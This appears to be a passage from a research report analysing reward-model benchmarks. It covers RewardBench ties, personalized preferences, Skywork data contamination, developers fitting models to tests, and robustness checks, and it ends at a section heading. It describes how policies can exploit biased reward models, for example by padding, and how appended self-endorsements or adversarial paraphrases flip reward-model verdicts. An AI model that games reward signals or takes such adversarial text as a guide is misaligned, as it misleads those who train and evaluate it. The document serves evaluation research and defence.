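Some prompts have many equally good answers. When neither answer in a pair is better, the label is random, so the highest attainable pairwise accuracy is 50%. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 instead scores a reward model on whether it rates every right answer above every wrong one, and on how the gap in scores between right and wrong answers compares with the spread of scores among the right ones.

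Here are made-up scores that two reward models might give to three of the seven right answers, and one wrong answer, to "Name a color of the rainbow". The gap is the difference between the scores of the lowest-scored right answer and the wrong answer.

| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) | Spread of right answers | Gap to wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
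| Model B | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

Both models score every right answer above the wrong one, but only in model A is the gap between the right answers and the wrong one larger than the spread among the right answers. A policy trained against model B would gain six times as much reward from switching from violet to red, both right answers, as from switching from brown, the wrong answer, to violet. Training would therefore reward it more for giving everyone the same answer than for no longer giving wrong ones.

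High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a good Ties score. In Malik and colleagues' results, the standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model has the best overall average but scores 81.2 on Ties, below the older INF-ORM's 86.2. The Ties subset is small enough that this difference could be due to chance. The Skywork-Reward-V2 version built on Qwen3 8B is further behind, at 72.9.

One possible explanation is that Skywork's annotators favoured pairs with a clear winner, which may teach a reward model to spread its scores out even when it shouldn't. This can't be the full explanation, because the standard Skywork model still scores above the 76.4 that Malik and colleagues got from the same Llama base model with different data.

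Ties covers only answers that are equal by definition. It has no prompts where half of readers love one answer and half love another, which is a different situation even though $q$ is 0.5 in both.

### Whose preferences a reward model predicts

The highest possible score also depends on the information the reward model has about the person who supplied the label. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a pair because 60% of them like short answers and 40% like long ones. A reward model given only the text can't score above 60% on such pairs. If it were also given the reader's preference for short or long answers, it could approach 100%, limited only by people's inconsistency in their own choices.

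Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built the test *Personalized RewardBench* around this kind of difference. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user and is accompanied by that user's earlier questions and about five criteria for a satisfying answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen answer that followed the criteria and a rejected answer that deliberately avoided them. For one workplace question, the criteria included communication with a supervisor. The chosen answer recommended a structured conversation, while the rejected one kept to narrow technical points.

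In the main test, the reward models received the question and the answers but no information about the user. The table compares them with a simple classifier trained only on the frequency of words like "the" and "of", and with Gemini 3 Flash when it also received the user's history and criteria.

| Accuracy (%) | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-word classifier | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
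| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B standard | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no user information | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with history and criteria | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

Ma and colleagues interpret the gap of more than 20 points as a failure to infer and apply what individual users want, but in the main test the models had no user information to infer this from. If the criteria were entirely personal, even a perfect reward model would score 50% without that information. The models score higher partly because the criteria overlap with what most people want, as in the workplace example. Human raters also gave the rejected answers somewhat lower marks for general quality, with 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen answers.

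The top scores, however, overstate what a reward model could achieve in ordinary use. Gemini wrote the answers from the same criteria it later used to judge them, whereas a reward model would usually have to infer the criteria from what the user had said before. When Ma and colleagues added users' raw histories to the prompt, existing reward models got worse. Using a separate model to turn each history into a list of likely criteria reversed the loss, and often improved on the scores obtained without any user information. This suggests that the histories contain useful information, but that the reward models tested couldn't use it directly.

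### Personal or pooled preferences

A reward model could get the highest possible score on pooled votes and still, on every pair where people split 60/40, favour the answer that 40% of them like less. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that this makes pooled votes the wrong target. A single reward describes an average user who may not exist, and someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and directness loses out on all three. Annotators are also a narrower group than users, as most are English-speaking, Western and educated.

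When a well-fitted reward model is trained on pooled preferences, the gap between its scores for two responses reflects how evenly people are split. Gârbacea therefore goes too far in adding that pooled training leaves a model unable to distinguish pairs on which everyone agrees from pairs on which people are evenly split. However, the model can't distinguish a pair that leaves everyone indifferent from one on which two groups have strong and opposite preferences, because the gap is near zero in both cases.

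Optimisation can make the loss to the minority much larger than the original split. A 60/40 split corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41. With the penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ that Malik and colleagues used, a policy trained all the way to the optimum would multiply the odds in favour of the majority's answer by

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.05} \approx 3{,}300$$

If the two answers were equally likely before training, the model would almost never give the minority's answer afterwards. Real training runs stop well short of this, but they also make that answer less likely.

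There are still strong reasons to pool preferences. Shared preferences give everyone a common standard, so outsiders can audit a system and hold its developer to account. A system that adapts to each user needs detailed profiles, which could also help it manipulate people or show them only what they already believe. People's preferences shift with mood and context, so a personal model may learn noise. Pooled systems already serve hundreds of millions of people, many of whom may be satisfied enough that the benefits of personalisation don't outweigh its drawbacks.

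Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never had a personal model to compare with, and that add-on parameters make such models affordable. She largely accepts the case for common standards. She would personalise style, tone, length and technical level, require safeguards on value-laden topics, and keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. This narrows the dispute considerably, since accuracy and safety make up much of what the RewardBench suites test.

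Hong and colleagues' results fit that division quite well. They gave judge models a short profile of each user, covering seven traits such as age group, region and AI use. Their own judge improved from 76.9% to 81.9%, almost level with the human annotators, who had no profiles. On pairs where the better answer suited the user's preferred style, all 19 judges improved, by 10.7 points on average. On pairs that depended on recognising the user's present state or underlying need, the profile didn't help on average.

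Using a profile to write better answers proved harder than using it to predict choices. Hong and colleagues had seven assistants answer with and without the profile. Their judge model, which also saw the profile, preferred the tailored answer only 45.2% of the time. Tailored answers won 50.2% of comparisons when there was no earlier conversation, but only 41.2% when there was. The earlier messages may already have given the assistant much of the information in the profile. The profiles are crude, and the users themselves did not judge the answers.

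## Contamination and fitting to the test

A reward model can score close to the maximum on a benchmark and still be mediocre at judging answers unlike those in the benchmark. This can happen if its training data contains the test items, or if its developers chose that data because it raised the test score. Many of the leading models may also be built from the same base model and data, so twenty high scores would count as far fewer than twenty independent results. Skywork's reward models have raised all three concerns, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

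### The overlap with RewardBench

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe Skywork's first preference dataset, which had only 80,000 pairs that they selected and filtered from public sources. The larger of the two models they trained on it took first place on RewardBench.

Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, then compared the dataset with his benchmark and posted the results on GitHub as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. His counts of overlapping prompts add up to 673 of RewardBench's 2,985. These include 233 mathematics problems and 297 coding problems, together more than a third of the Reasoning section.

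Lambert called the contamination unintentional, which is plausible because it could have happened without anyone looking at RewardBench. He traced it to a dataset made with Magpie, a method that gives a chat model an empty conversation and has it generate the user's question. The model in this case was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert guesses that Meta had trained it on some of the same prompts that are in RewardBench, so it reproduced them when generating questions. Skywork then mixed the results into its data.

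The count also makes the overlap look more serious than it is. Lambert's script compared only prompts and counted any shared run of seven words as a match. Some of the matches he lists look like the same prompt, but a stock phrase can also produce a match. Even an identical prompt doesn't reveal which of the benchmark's two answers is better unless the training pair contains the same answers.

Version 0.2 of Skywork's dataset leaves out the matching samples. The 27-billion-parameter model trained on it still scores 94.3% on RewardBench, so the overlap Lambert found can't be the main reason these models do well there.

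### What word matching misses

Lambert's script looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. This works for copies but not for paraphrases. Take these two made-up questions:

- A train leaves the station at noon travelling at 60 miles per hour. When does it reach a town 150 miles away?
- A town lies 150 miles from a station. If a train sets off at 12:00 and averages 60 mph, what time does it arrive?

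A test question and its paraphrase can have the same answer but share no run of words longer than two. A contamination check that looks for longer shared runs would miss the paraphrase, and lowering its threshold to two words would flag almost every pair of English texts. Language models can produce thousands of such paraphrases, and much public preference data comes from language models, so paraphrased test questions can enter the training data without anyone intending to cheat.

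For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used Lambert's script to compare their training data with all their evaluation benchmarks. They removed any training pair whose opening prompt shared a run of 13 words with a test prompt, a looser rule than Lambert's, which required only seven. The 13-word rule misses any overlap with test prompts of twelve words or fewer, and it ignores the answers. The revised paper adds a later check that looked for shared runs of 5 to 13 words and used a language model as a judge. This check should catch more, although a thorough paraphrase may not share even five words in a row with the original.

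Zhilin Wang argues in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that n-gram matching can also miss multiple-choice questions if someone shuffles the options or labels them "a." instead of "A)". This is only partly true of Lambert's script. The library it uses ignores capitalization, punctuation and one-letter words by default, so new labels make no difference. Shuffling the options leaves the question itself unchanged, so a long enough question will still match, but the script is more likely to miss a paraphrased question.

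The benchmarks also overlap with each other. RewardBench and RM-Bench both draw on AlpacaEval and XSTest, two existing sets of test prompts. JudgeBench and PPE Correctness both use MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions, so a reward model that had memorised answers to MMLU-Pro would do better on both benchmarks. Some of the seven benchmark results are therefore related, which may partly explain why one model could lead on all seven, a result Wang found suspicious.

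### Choosing data by its test scores

Developers can fit a reward model to a benchmark without using any of its test items, by choosing training data that raises the score. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets. On PPE Preference, which consists of Chatbot Arena votes, the model trained on 100,000 Arena votes scored highest, at 69.4%, and one trained on another set of Arena votes came second. The model trained on the same 100,000 votes scored only 74.5% on RewardBench, where one trained on a dataset called Infinity-Preference reached 88.1%. A developer who cared about one benchmark could gain many points on it by choosing among these datasets, and the resulting model might be no better overall.

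Reporting only the best of many models also inflates the score by chance. If a team trains 40 equally good reward models with independent errors and reports the best score, that score will exceed the true average by about 2.2 standard errors. That is roughly 0.6 points on RewardBench and more than 4 on JudgeBench, where the standard error is about 2 points. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because the errors of models tested on the same items tend to be correlated. This effect could explain a narrow lead on JudgeBench, but not the 21 points by which the standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model beats its predecessor on PPE Correctness, or the 28 points on RM-Bench.

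Liu and colleagues tracked the average benchmark score throughout the building of their data, and they advise other developers to stop buying data once another million pairs adds less than about 0.3 points. This makes the benchmarks part of development, when ideally they would be used only for the final evaluation. However, the loop that picked new training pairs responded to errors on Skywork's own human-verified pairs, not to errors on the benchmarks. Its link to RewardBench is more indirect, through the data it started from, which was the cleaned version of the 80,000 pairs whose selection had already produced a RewardBench leader.

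### Many models, few ancestors

Liu and colleagues took the shared base model or training data of 16 of the top 20 RewardBench models as a sign that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024. The shared ancestry also affects how much the leaderboard can tell us about reward modelling in general. If the errors of 20 models have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, their average carries about as much information as

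$$\frac{20}{1 + 19 \times 0.5} \approx 1.9$$

independent models. Any overlap between the shared data and the benchmark would raise all their scores together, and agreement among them would look like confirmation.

Several teams modified the loss function of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model and published the results as new models. One of them, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, raised the RewardBench score from 94.3% to 95.0%, but its average over seven benchmarks is 71.0, slightly below the original's 71.2. Liu and colleagues found that the original had the best average of the whole group. Judging by the other benchmarks, the teams moved up the leaderboard without making a better reward model.

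The reward models scoring in the mid-90s shared a base model, so their scores were never strong evidence that many different approaches had converged on a solution. The shared base model may still be a good one, and a good base model should produce good reward models.

### The check from RewardBench 2

A new benchmark can help show whether models were fitted to the old one. Malik and colleagues compared scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 for existing models and for reward models they had trained themselves. The two scores were less correlated for the existing models than for their own, which they took as a sign of possible "metric capture", meaning that outside developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark.

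This is rather weak evidence. Malik and colleagues give no coefficient alongside the claim, and their own models all came from one controlled set-up, whereas the outside models differ in many more ways. A narrow range of scores also lowers a correlation, even without any tuning. Across the eight earlier open reward models in Liu and colleagues' main comparison, the correlation between the two RewardBench scores works out at 0.84. Across the five that score above 93% on the original, it is only 0.34. With so few models neither number is precise, but they show how much the range matters. Tuning should also make the outside models do worse on the new test than their old scores would predict, and a low correlation doesn't show whether they do.

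Malik and colleagues' own models were also an imperfect control, because the team trained some of them on Skywork's preference data. Those models may have inherited whatever fit to RewardBench that data had, which would make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

The original Skywork 8-billion-parameter model and the best model that Malik and colleagues trained from the same Llama base have almost the same average on RewardBench 2, 73.1 and 72.8, but their scores on individual subsets differ. Skywork's model is ahead by 5.5 points on Focus and 3.7 on Safety, which are updated versions of RewardBench sections. It is behind by 4.4 on Factuality, 1.9 on Precise Instruction Following and 2.3 on Ties, which are new. One would expect this pattern if Skywork had selected data for the kinds of question in the old benchmark. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each of the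 three deficits is small enough to be chance and the models are about level on Math, which also has a predecessor in RewardBench.

Contamination is less of a concern for the later Skywork models' scores on RewardBench 2. Most of the benchmark's prompts were unpublished before June 2025, and Malik and colleagues checked them for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. The score rose from 71.8 for v0.2 to 84.1 for the standard Skywork-Reward-V2 release, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. Leaked prompts probably don't explain most of this 12-point gain, because the questions had been public for barely a month when the new model was released. The new model may still have been trained on many pairs constructed in a similar way.

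### Wang's test on JudgeBench

Skywork didn't release the data for its second series, so Wang looked for indirect signs of fitting. He used the 154 knowledge items in *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025). Each item pairs a right answer with a wrong one, both taken from GPT-4o's repeated attempts at the same MMLU-Pro question. The prompts end with an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, as in KKKKK, which Wang supposes was meant to help a program find the answer.

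The instruction has nothing to do with the question. Wang deleted it from the prompts and the five-letter strings from the answers, then scored the pairs again. Each answer still stated its chosen letter elsewhere. He reasoned that a reward model not fitted to the JudgeBench format should score the same as before.

| Reward model (all about 8B) | Original (%) | Edited (%) | Correct items, of 154 | Items lost |
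|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, experimental | 80.5 | 66.9 | 124 → 103 | 21 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, standard Llama | 74.7 | 70.1 | 115 → 108 | 7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 69.5 | 63.6 | 107 → 98 | 9 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.1, Llama | 58.5 | 53.0 | 90 → 82 | 8 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Llama | 59.7 | 53.9 | 92 → 83 | 9 |

The experimental model lost 13.6 points, and the others lost between 4.6 and 5.9. The experimental model had led the standard one by nine items and now trailed it by five.

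A net loss of 21 items is hard to attribute to chance. Even if 31 items went from right to wrong and 10 went the other way, the loss would be more than three standard errors. But the case for fitting to the test depends on the experimental model losing more than the others, which is less certain. Its net loss was 14 items larger than the standard model's. Treating the two models as independent, that difference is about 2.6 standard errors if no item improved for either model, and about 1.7 if ten improved for each. Wang reports only the totals, so we can't tell which is closer.

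The starting scores are also slightly uncertain. Liu and colleagues' own figures for the same items correspond to 123 correct for the experimental model and 118 for the standard one. From those baselines, the experimental model lost 20 items and the standard one lost 10, a ratio of two to one rather than three to one.

The edit can't make a reward model that guesses any worse, so it may be fairer to compare the share of its lead over guessing that each model lost. By that measure, the experimental model lost 45%, and the two oldest models lost 60% and 65%. Only the standard model (19%) and the Qwen model (30%) lost less than the experimental model. The percentages for the oldest models are very rough because those models scored so close to 50%, but the experimental model no longer stands out from all the others, though it still stands out from the standard model, its closest relative.

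Explanations other than contamination could account for at least part of the drop. All five models got worse, including v0.1, whose training data was released in September 2024, before the JudgeBench paper. The repeated letters state the answer near the end of the text, where a reward model produces its score, so removing them may make the answer harder to read. Deleting them may also have left some answers with awkward endings. The experimental model's extra training data may have contained many multiple-choice questions from sources other than JudgeBench, with answers in this format. The model would then have learned to depend on the format without seeing a test item, but its score would still overstate how well it judges answers written in other ways.

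Direct copying seems a poor explanation for the difference between the experimental and standard models. The experimental model's extra data consisted of discarded pairs with the labels swapped, so a correctly labelled JudgeBench item among them would have taught the model the wrong answer. The instruction's main sentence is 15 words long, so the 13-word rule in Skywork's filter should also have removed any training pair with that sentence in its opening prompt. The training data could still have included a reworded version, or the letter strings in answers, which the filter didn't check.

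Wang also suggested that the Llama base model might have contributed, perhaps through some interaction between its own training and the preference data. He said that Llama beat Qwen3 by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench after training on the same data, but those gaps match the scores of the experimental model, which had extra data. For the two models that shared their data, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6. Liu and colleagues' later results also include a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. It averages 82.8 over the seven benchmarks, closer to Llama's 85.8 than to Qwen3's 79.3, so whatever makes the data work so well with Llama is not entirely specific to that model.

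Wang wrote that the experimental model "possibly (but not definitively)" owed its scores to gaming, and he called his design imperfect. His test can give false negatives as well as false positives. For example, a model that had memorised the MMLU-Pro answers could pass easily, because the edit leaves the questions unchanged.

Taken at face value, the drop would lower the experimental model's JudgeBench average by about 3.4 points and its average over all seven benchmarks by about half a point, which would hardly change its ranking. The finding matters more as a warning about the other benchmarks, because nobody has reported a comparable edit for most of them.

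### Undisclosed data and the market for lemons

Wang's broader complaint is about incentives. He borrows the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars would rather not sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and drives out more good cars.

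In Wang's version, the honest sellers are the developers who publish their training data. Anyone can search that data for test items, so these developers have little to gain from gaming a benchmark. Developers who publish only the model can game it with much less risk. If the field judges models only by their scores, the secretive developers will rank higher, and those who work openly may give up.

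Skywork's history fits the first half of this argument quite well. Lambert could find the overlap in the first dataset because Skywork had published it, and he responded by adding a flag to the RewardBench leaderboard for models known to have trained on it. Wang points out that such a flag gives developers a reason to hide their data. Skywork kept the data for its next series private, and the only outside evidence about contamination is an experiment on 154 items. The revised paper also seems to describe some work that can't have gone into the July models, which had the record scores. It names GPT-OSS-120B among the models that labelled data in the final stage, but OpenAI didn't release that model until August 2025.

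Skywork may have withheld the data for reasons other than avoiding scrutiny. Wang accepts that companies may have business reasons for secrecy, and a collection from more than 40 sources raises legal and privacy problems. A scan by Liu and colleagues flagged about 28,000 samples as possibly containing personal information.

The second half of the argument is weaker. Akerlof's buyers can't inspect a car properly before paying for it, but anyone can download an open reward model for free and try it. Wang's experiment needed no access to the training data. A best-of-N trial on a developer's own prompts takes fairly little compute, although a full RLHF run takes a lot. Users can therefore learn a good deal about a reward model's quality if they don't rely on the leaderboard alone.

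Wang also offers no evidence that open developers are leaving; he says only that they might. Malik and colleagues released new reward models trained on public data in June 2025, and NVIDIA has continued its public HelpSteer series, on which Wang himself has worked. But the best of the Malik models scores 76.1 on RewardBench 2, 8 points behind the standard Skywork release. If such a gap persists, whether because of better data or fitting to the tests, a developer who publishes everything may struggle to get noticed.

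Wang's most immediate remedy is to label every leaderboard entry as open-source, open-weight or closed, which would at least stop penalising disclosure. He also suggests private test sets. With labels, readers could see which scores outsiders can check, but someone would still have to check them. The first Skywork dataset was checked only after models trained on it had reached the top of the leaderboard.

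## Errors that average accuracy hides

Even if a reward model's benchmark score is valid, the model may provide a poor training signal, because its remaining mistakes may all be biased in the same direction. Accuracy measures how often the model is wrong, but not what its mistakes have in common or whether trivial rewording would change a correct verdict.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose two reward models judge the same 1,000 pairs, and the longer answer is better in 600 of them. Model A makes its mistakes at random, while Model B makes mistakes only when the shorter answer is better.

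| Accuracy | Better answer is longer (600 pairs) | Better answer is shorter (400 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 100% | 75% | 90% |

Suppose two reward models, A and B, have the same average accuracy, so a leaderboard ranks them equally. A's mistakes favour longer answers on some prompts and shorter ones on others, so in training they don't consistently push the policy towards either. B's mistakes all favour longer answers, so they reward padding. Once the policy starts padding, more of the comparisons will be between a concise good answer and a long-winded worse one, which is the kind B is worst at judging.

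In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between real models. They froze each reward model and trained a small classifier on its internal state to predict labels for six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. Two reward models built on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models had nearly the same average over the six, 74.6% and 74.4%, but on telling harmful answers from harmless ones, the first scored 74.0% and the second 54.5%. This test measures what information a reward model's internal state contains, which the model doesn't necessarily use when it assigns a reward.

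### Rewording the benchmark

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't change which answer is better. Some changes are cosmetic, such as adding ten quotation marks on either side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, a language model's paraphrase, or a translation into Spanish and back. The rest are subject-specific, such as renaming the variables in a program. Most changes affect both answers alike, so a loss of style shouldn't favour either.

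Ten of the reward models ranked highest on RewardBench at the time were tested on changed inputs. Accuracy fell substantially across models and types of change, in many cases to below 50%. A model that guesses gets about half the pairs right, so one that scores well below 50% must be relying on some cue that points to the wrong answer.

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the format reveals which answer is correct. The chosen answer always puts its final result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected answer always puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. After the swap, the format favours the wrong answer, so accuracy without any such cue would probably be somewhere in between. If it were halfway, the cue would add about 11 points to the mathematics score and 1.4 points to the overall score, which is more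 than the 0.8 points that separated the four leading models before Skywork-Reward-V2.

Wu and colleagues also trained two reward models, one in the standard way and one with an extra penalty for giving different scores to an answer and its paraphrase.

| Accuracy (%), original → altered pairs | Standard training | With paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
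| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The standard reward model scores higher in every section of the original benchmark, but the more robust model scores higher in three of the four once the pairs change. When Wu and colleagues used both kinds of reward model to improve a language model's answers, the answers from the more robust kind won up to 59% of comparisons, so a developer who chose by the leaderboard would have picked the worse model.

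The drops exaggerate how fragile reward models are in ordinary use. A plain paraphrase lowered the standard model's accuracy by 5 to 12 points, depending on the section, and most of the other drops come from stranger changes. One shifts every letter of the prompt 13 places in the alphabet and another misspells three words in ten, and people would also make more mistakes on those pairs.

### A statistical test for weak spots

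A fall in accuracy on a few hundred altered pairs could be luck, and accuracy also misses any change that weakens a verdict without reversing it. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, try to deal with both problems by testing the reward model's confidence. For each pair $i$, they compute the Bradley–Terry probability of the chosen answer before the change, $p_i$, and after it, $p_i'$. From the differences $d_i = p_i - p_i'$ they calculate an effect size and a test statistic:

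$$e = \frac{\bar d}{s_d}, \qquad t = e\sqrt{N}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference, $s_d$ its standard deviation and $N$ the number of pairs. If the change has no systematic effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Zang and colleagues therefore flip the signs at random many times and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one. They call a reward model unsuitable for that kind of input if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size is above a margin that the user chooses.

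For example, suppose a change lowers the average probability from 0.82 to 0.74 over 200 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The effect size is 0.4 and $t$ is about 5.7, far larger than chance would explain. Accuracy might not have changed, because 0.74 is still above 0.5.

Zang and colleagues ran the test on ten kinds of change and corrected for the false alarms that come from running many tests. They report that most reward models had a distinct pattern of weaknesses. Changes to the style of the answers did more damage than controlled noise. The models were robust in objective domains but brittle in subjective ones, which is a problem because developers now need them mostly for subjective domains.

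The effect size is a poor measure of how serious a weakness is, because it divides the average change by the standard deviation. If a change lowers the probability by an average of one percentage point, with a standard deviation of one point, the effect size is 1. If it lowers the probability by an average of 20 points, with a standard deviation of 50, the effect size is only 0.4, though the second change does far more harm. Zang and colleagues define suitability by the size of the average drop, but their decision rule compares the user's margin with the effect size, so readers also need the raw drop to interpret the verdicts.

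### Searching for changes that reverse a verdict

Random noise doesn't show what happens when something searches for a reward model's weak points. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers at ETH Zürich looked for small changes that would reverse correct verdicts. One of the models they tested was the standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 release. They used 2,312 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference data and searched in two ways:

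- **Paraphrase:** They computed which five words or word fragments in each answer had the most influence on the score gap, and had GPT-4o reword the text there without changing its meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, or until the verdict flipped.
- **Added phrases:** They put a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" at the end of the better answer and an endorsement at the end of the worse one. They tried five such combinations and counted a success if any of them worked.

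The Skywork model initially judged 61.9% of the pairs correctly. Paraphrases reversed 41.0% of those correct judgments, and added phrases reversed 36.0%. The model therefore stayed correct on about 37% of all pairs in the search for paraphrases and 40% in the search for added phrases.

These figures are closer to a worst case than to an error rate. The researchers searched only for rewordings that turned a right verdict wrong, although rewording could presumably also correct some of the model's wrong verdicts. People disagree a lot about the Anthropic pairs, and a reversal means little where the score gap is small. The paper also describes no human check that the reworded answers still deserved the same ranking. In one example, the original answer to someone who enjoys getting drunk began by saying that alcohol seemed to be a way of calming down. The paraphrase begins with "Wow" and calls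 alcohol the person's "go-to for unwinding". The advice that follows is the same, but a reader could reasonably like the new tone less.

Errors caused by the added phrases are harder to excuse, because an answer's praise for itself is no evidence that the answer is good. Zhilin Wang's experiment on JudgeBench had already suggested that the text at the end of an answer can strongly affect how the answer is judged.

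A second dataset paired the best reference answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with model-written answers labelled false. The Skywork model got only 28.4% of these pairs right, even with the original wording. Some of the labels are probably wrong, because the researchers labelled an answer false if it scored too low on an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answers. But random label errors would pull accuracy towards 50%, not below it, so the low score must have a systematic cause, either in how the dataset was made or in which answers the model scores highly.

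The researchers then examined the reward models' internal states with sparse autoencoders, which represent each state as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. A small classifier using these features distinguished paraphrased pairs from originals 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% using the raw internal state. Its accuracy was only 72.5% when Claude, rather than GPT-4o, had written the paraphrases, so it had probably also learned something about GPT-4o's style.

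They also trained an add-on that uses the same features to correct the Skywork model's scores. It restored 81.3% of the verdicts that added phrases had reversed, but only 20.5% of those reversed by paraphrase. The bias toward endorsements seems to be a fairly specific flaw that a developer can find and mostly remove, while the sensitivity to wording is more diffuse and harder to remove.

### Length and formatting on RM-Bench

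RM-Bench's three levels of difficulty show how far length and formatting sway a reward model. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, three at each level. The right answer has the more elaborate style at the easy level, the same style as the wrong answer at the middle level, and the less elaborate style at the hard level.

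Liu and colleagues report these results for INF-ORM and the experimental Skywork model. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Accuracy on RM-Bench (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Errors on hard pairs per error on easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 5.8 |
| Skywork 8B, experimental | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 2.7 |

INF-ORM does little better than chance at picking the correct answer when the wrong one looks more impressive. Its RewardBench score of 95.1%, only 2.7 points below the Skywork model's, barely reflects this weakness.

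The Skywork model gains 17 points over INF-ORM even on the normal pairs, where style can't help or hurt, so part of its improvement comes from recognising the right answer better. The gap between easy and hard pairs also shrinks from 38 points to 4, but this overstates how much of the style bias has gone. When a model scores the right answer well above the wrong one on nearly every pair, style can change the ranking on only a few. The Skywork model makes far fewer errors than INF-ORM, but its errors are still 2.7 times as likely to be on a hard pair as on an easy one.

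These scores also don't show that the model ignores style in general, because RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. The standard Skywork model also does far better on RM-Bench than its predecessor, yet adding endorsements and warnings could still reverse its ranking of more than a third of the Anthropic pairs it had ranked correctly.

### Reweighting the training data

The length bias starts in the preference data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite counts from open preference datasets in which the longer answer is chosen 56–63% of the time. Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. Liu and colleagues dealt with the problem by curating millions of new pairs, while Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted their existing pairs.

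Their method estimates how giving a training pair more weight would affect the model's loss on part of RM-Bench. They take many slightly varied copies of the trained reward model and compute what they call the susceptibility:

$$\chi_j = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is a copy's loss on, say, the hard pairs, $\ell_j$ is its loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ is its average training loss. If the copies that fit pair $j$ unusually well do badly on the hard pairs, $\chi_j$ is positive, and putting more weight on that pair would raise the hard-pair loss. The researchers use the $\chi_j$ values for all training pairs to solve for weights that should make the model better on hard pairs and worse on easy ones, then retrain it from scratch with those weights.

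They applied this to a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on version 0.2 of Skywork's first dataset. One version had three targets, one per difficulty level. Another treated each kind of prompt separately and had fifteen targets.

| Accuracy (%), average of five runs | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
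| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the intervention raised the model's accuracy by 14.2 points on hard pairs and lowered it by 14.0 points on easy ones. This removed more than half of the gap between easy and hard pairs, but average accuracy barely changed, so the effect can't be seen from the average alone.

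Accuracy on normal pairs didn't improve much in either version. Reweighting made the model rely less on style but not much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas the data behind Skywork-Reward-V2 did both. The weights come from RM-Bench losses, so the gain on hard pairs isn't independent evidence. RewardBench 2 is the fairer check, and the two versions lost 1.4 and 4.3 points on it.

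The method may be more useful for diagnosis than for repair. The three-target version did much worse on harmless requests that the policy should answer. Wang and colleagues traced this to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an ablation. The weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a Llama model. This suggests that the weights reflect something about the data, not just about one model.

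### Stereotypes that cancel out

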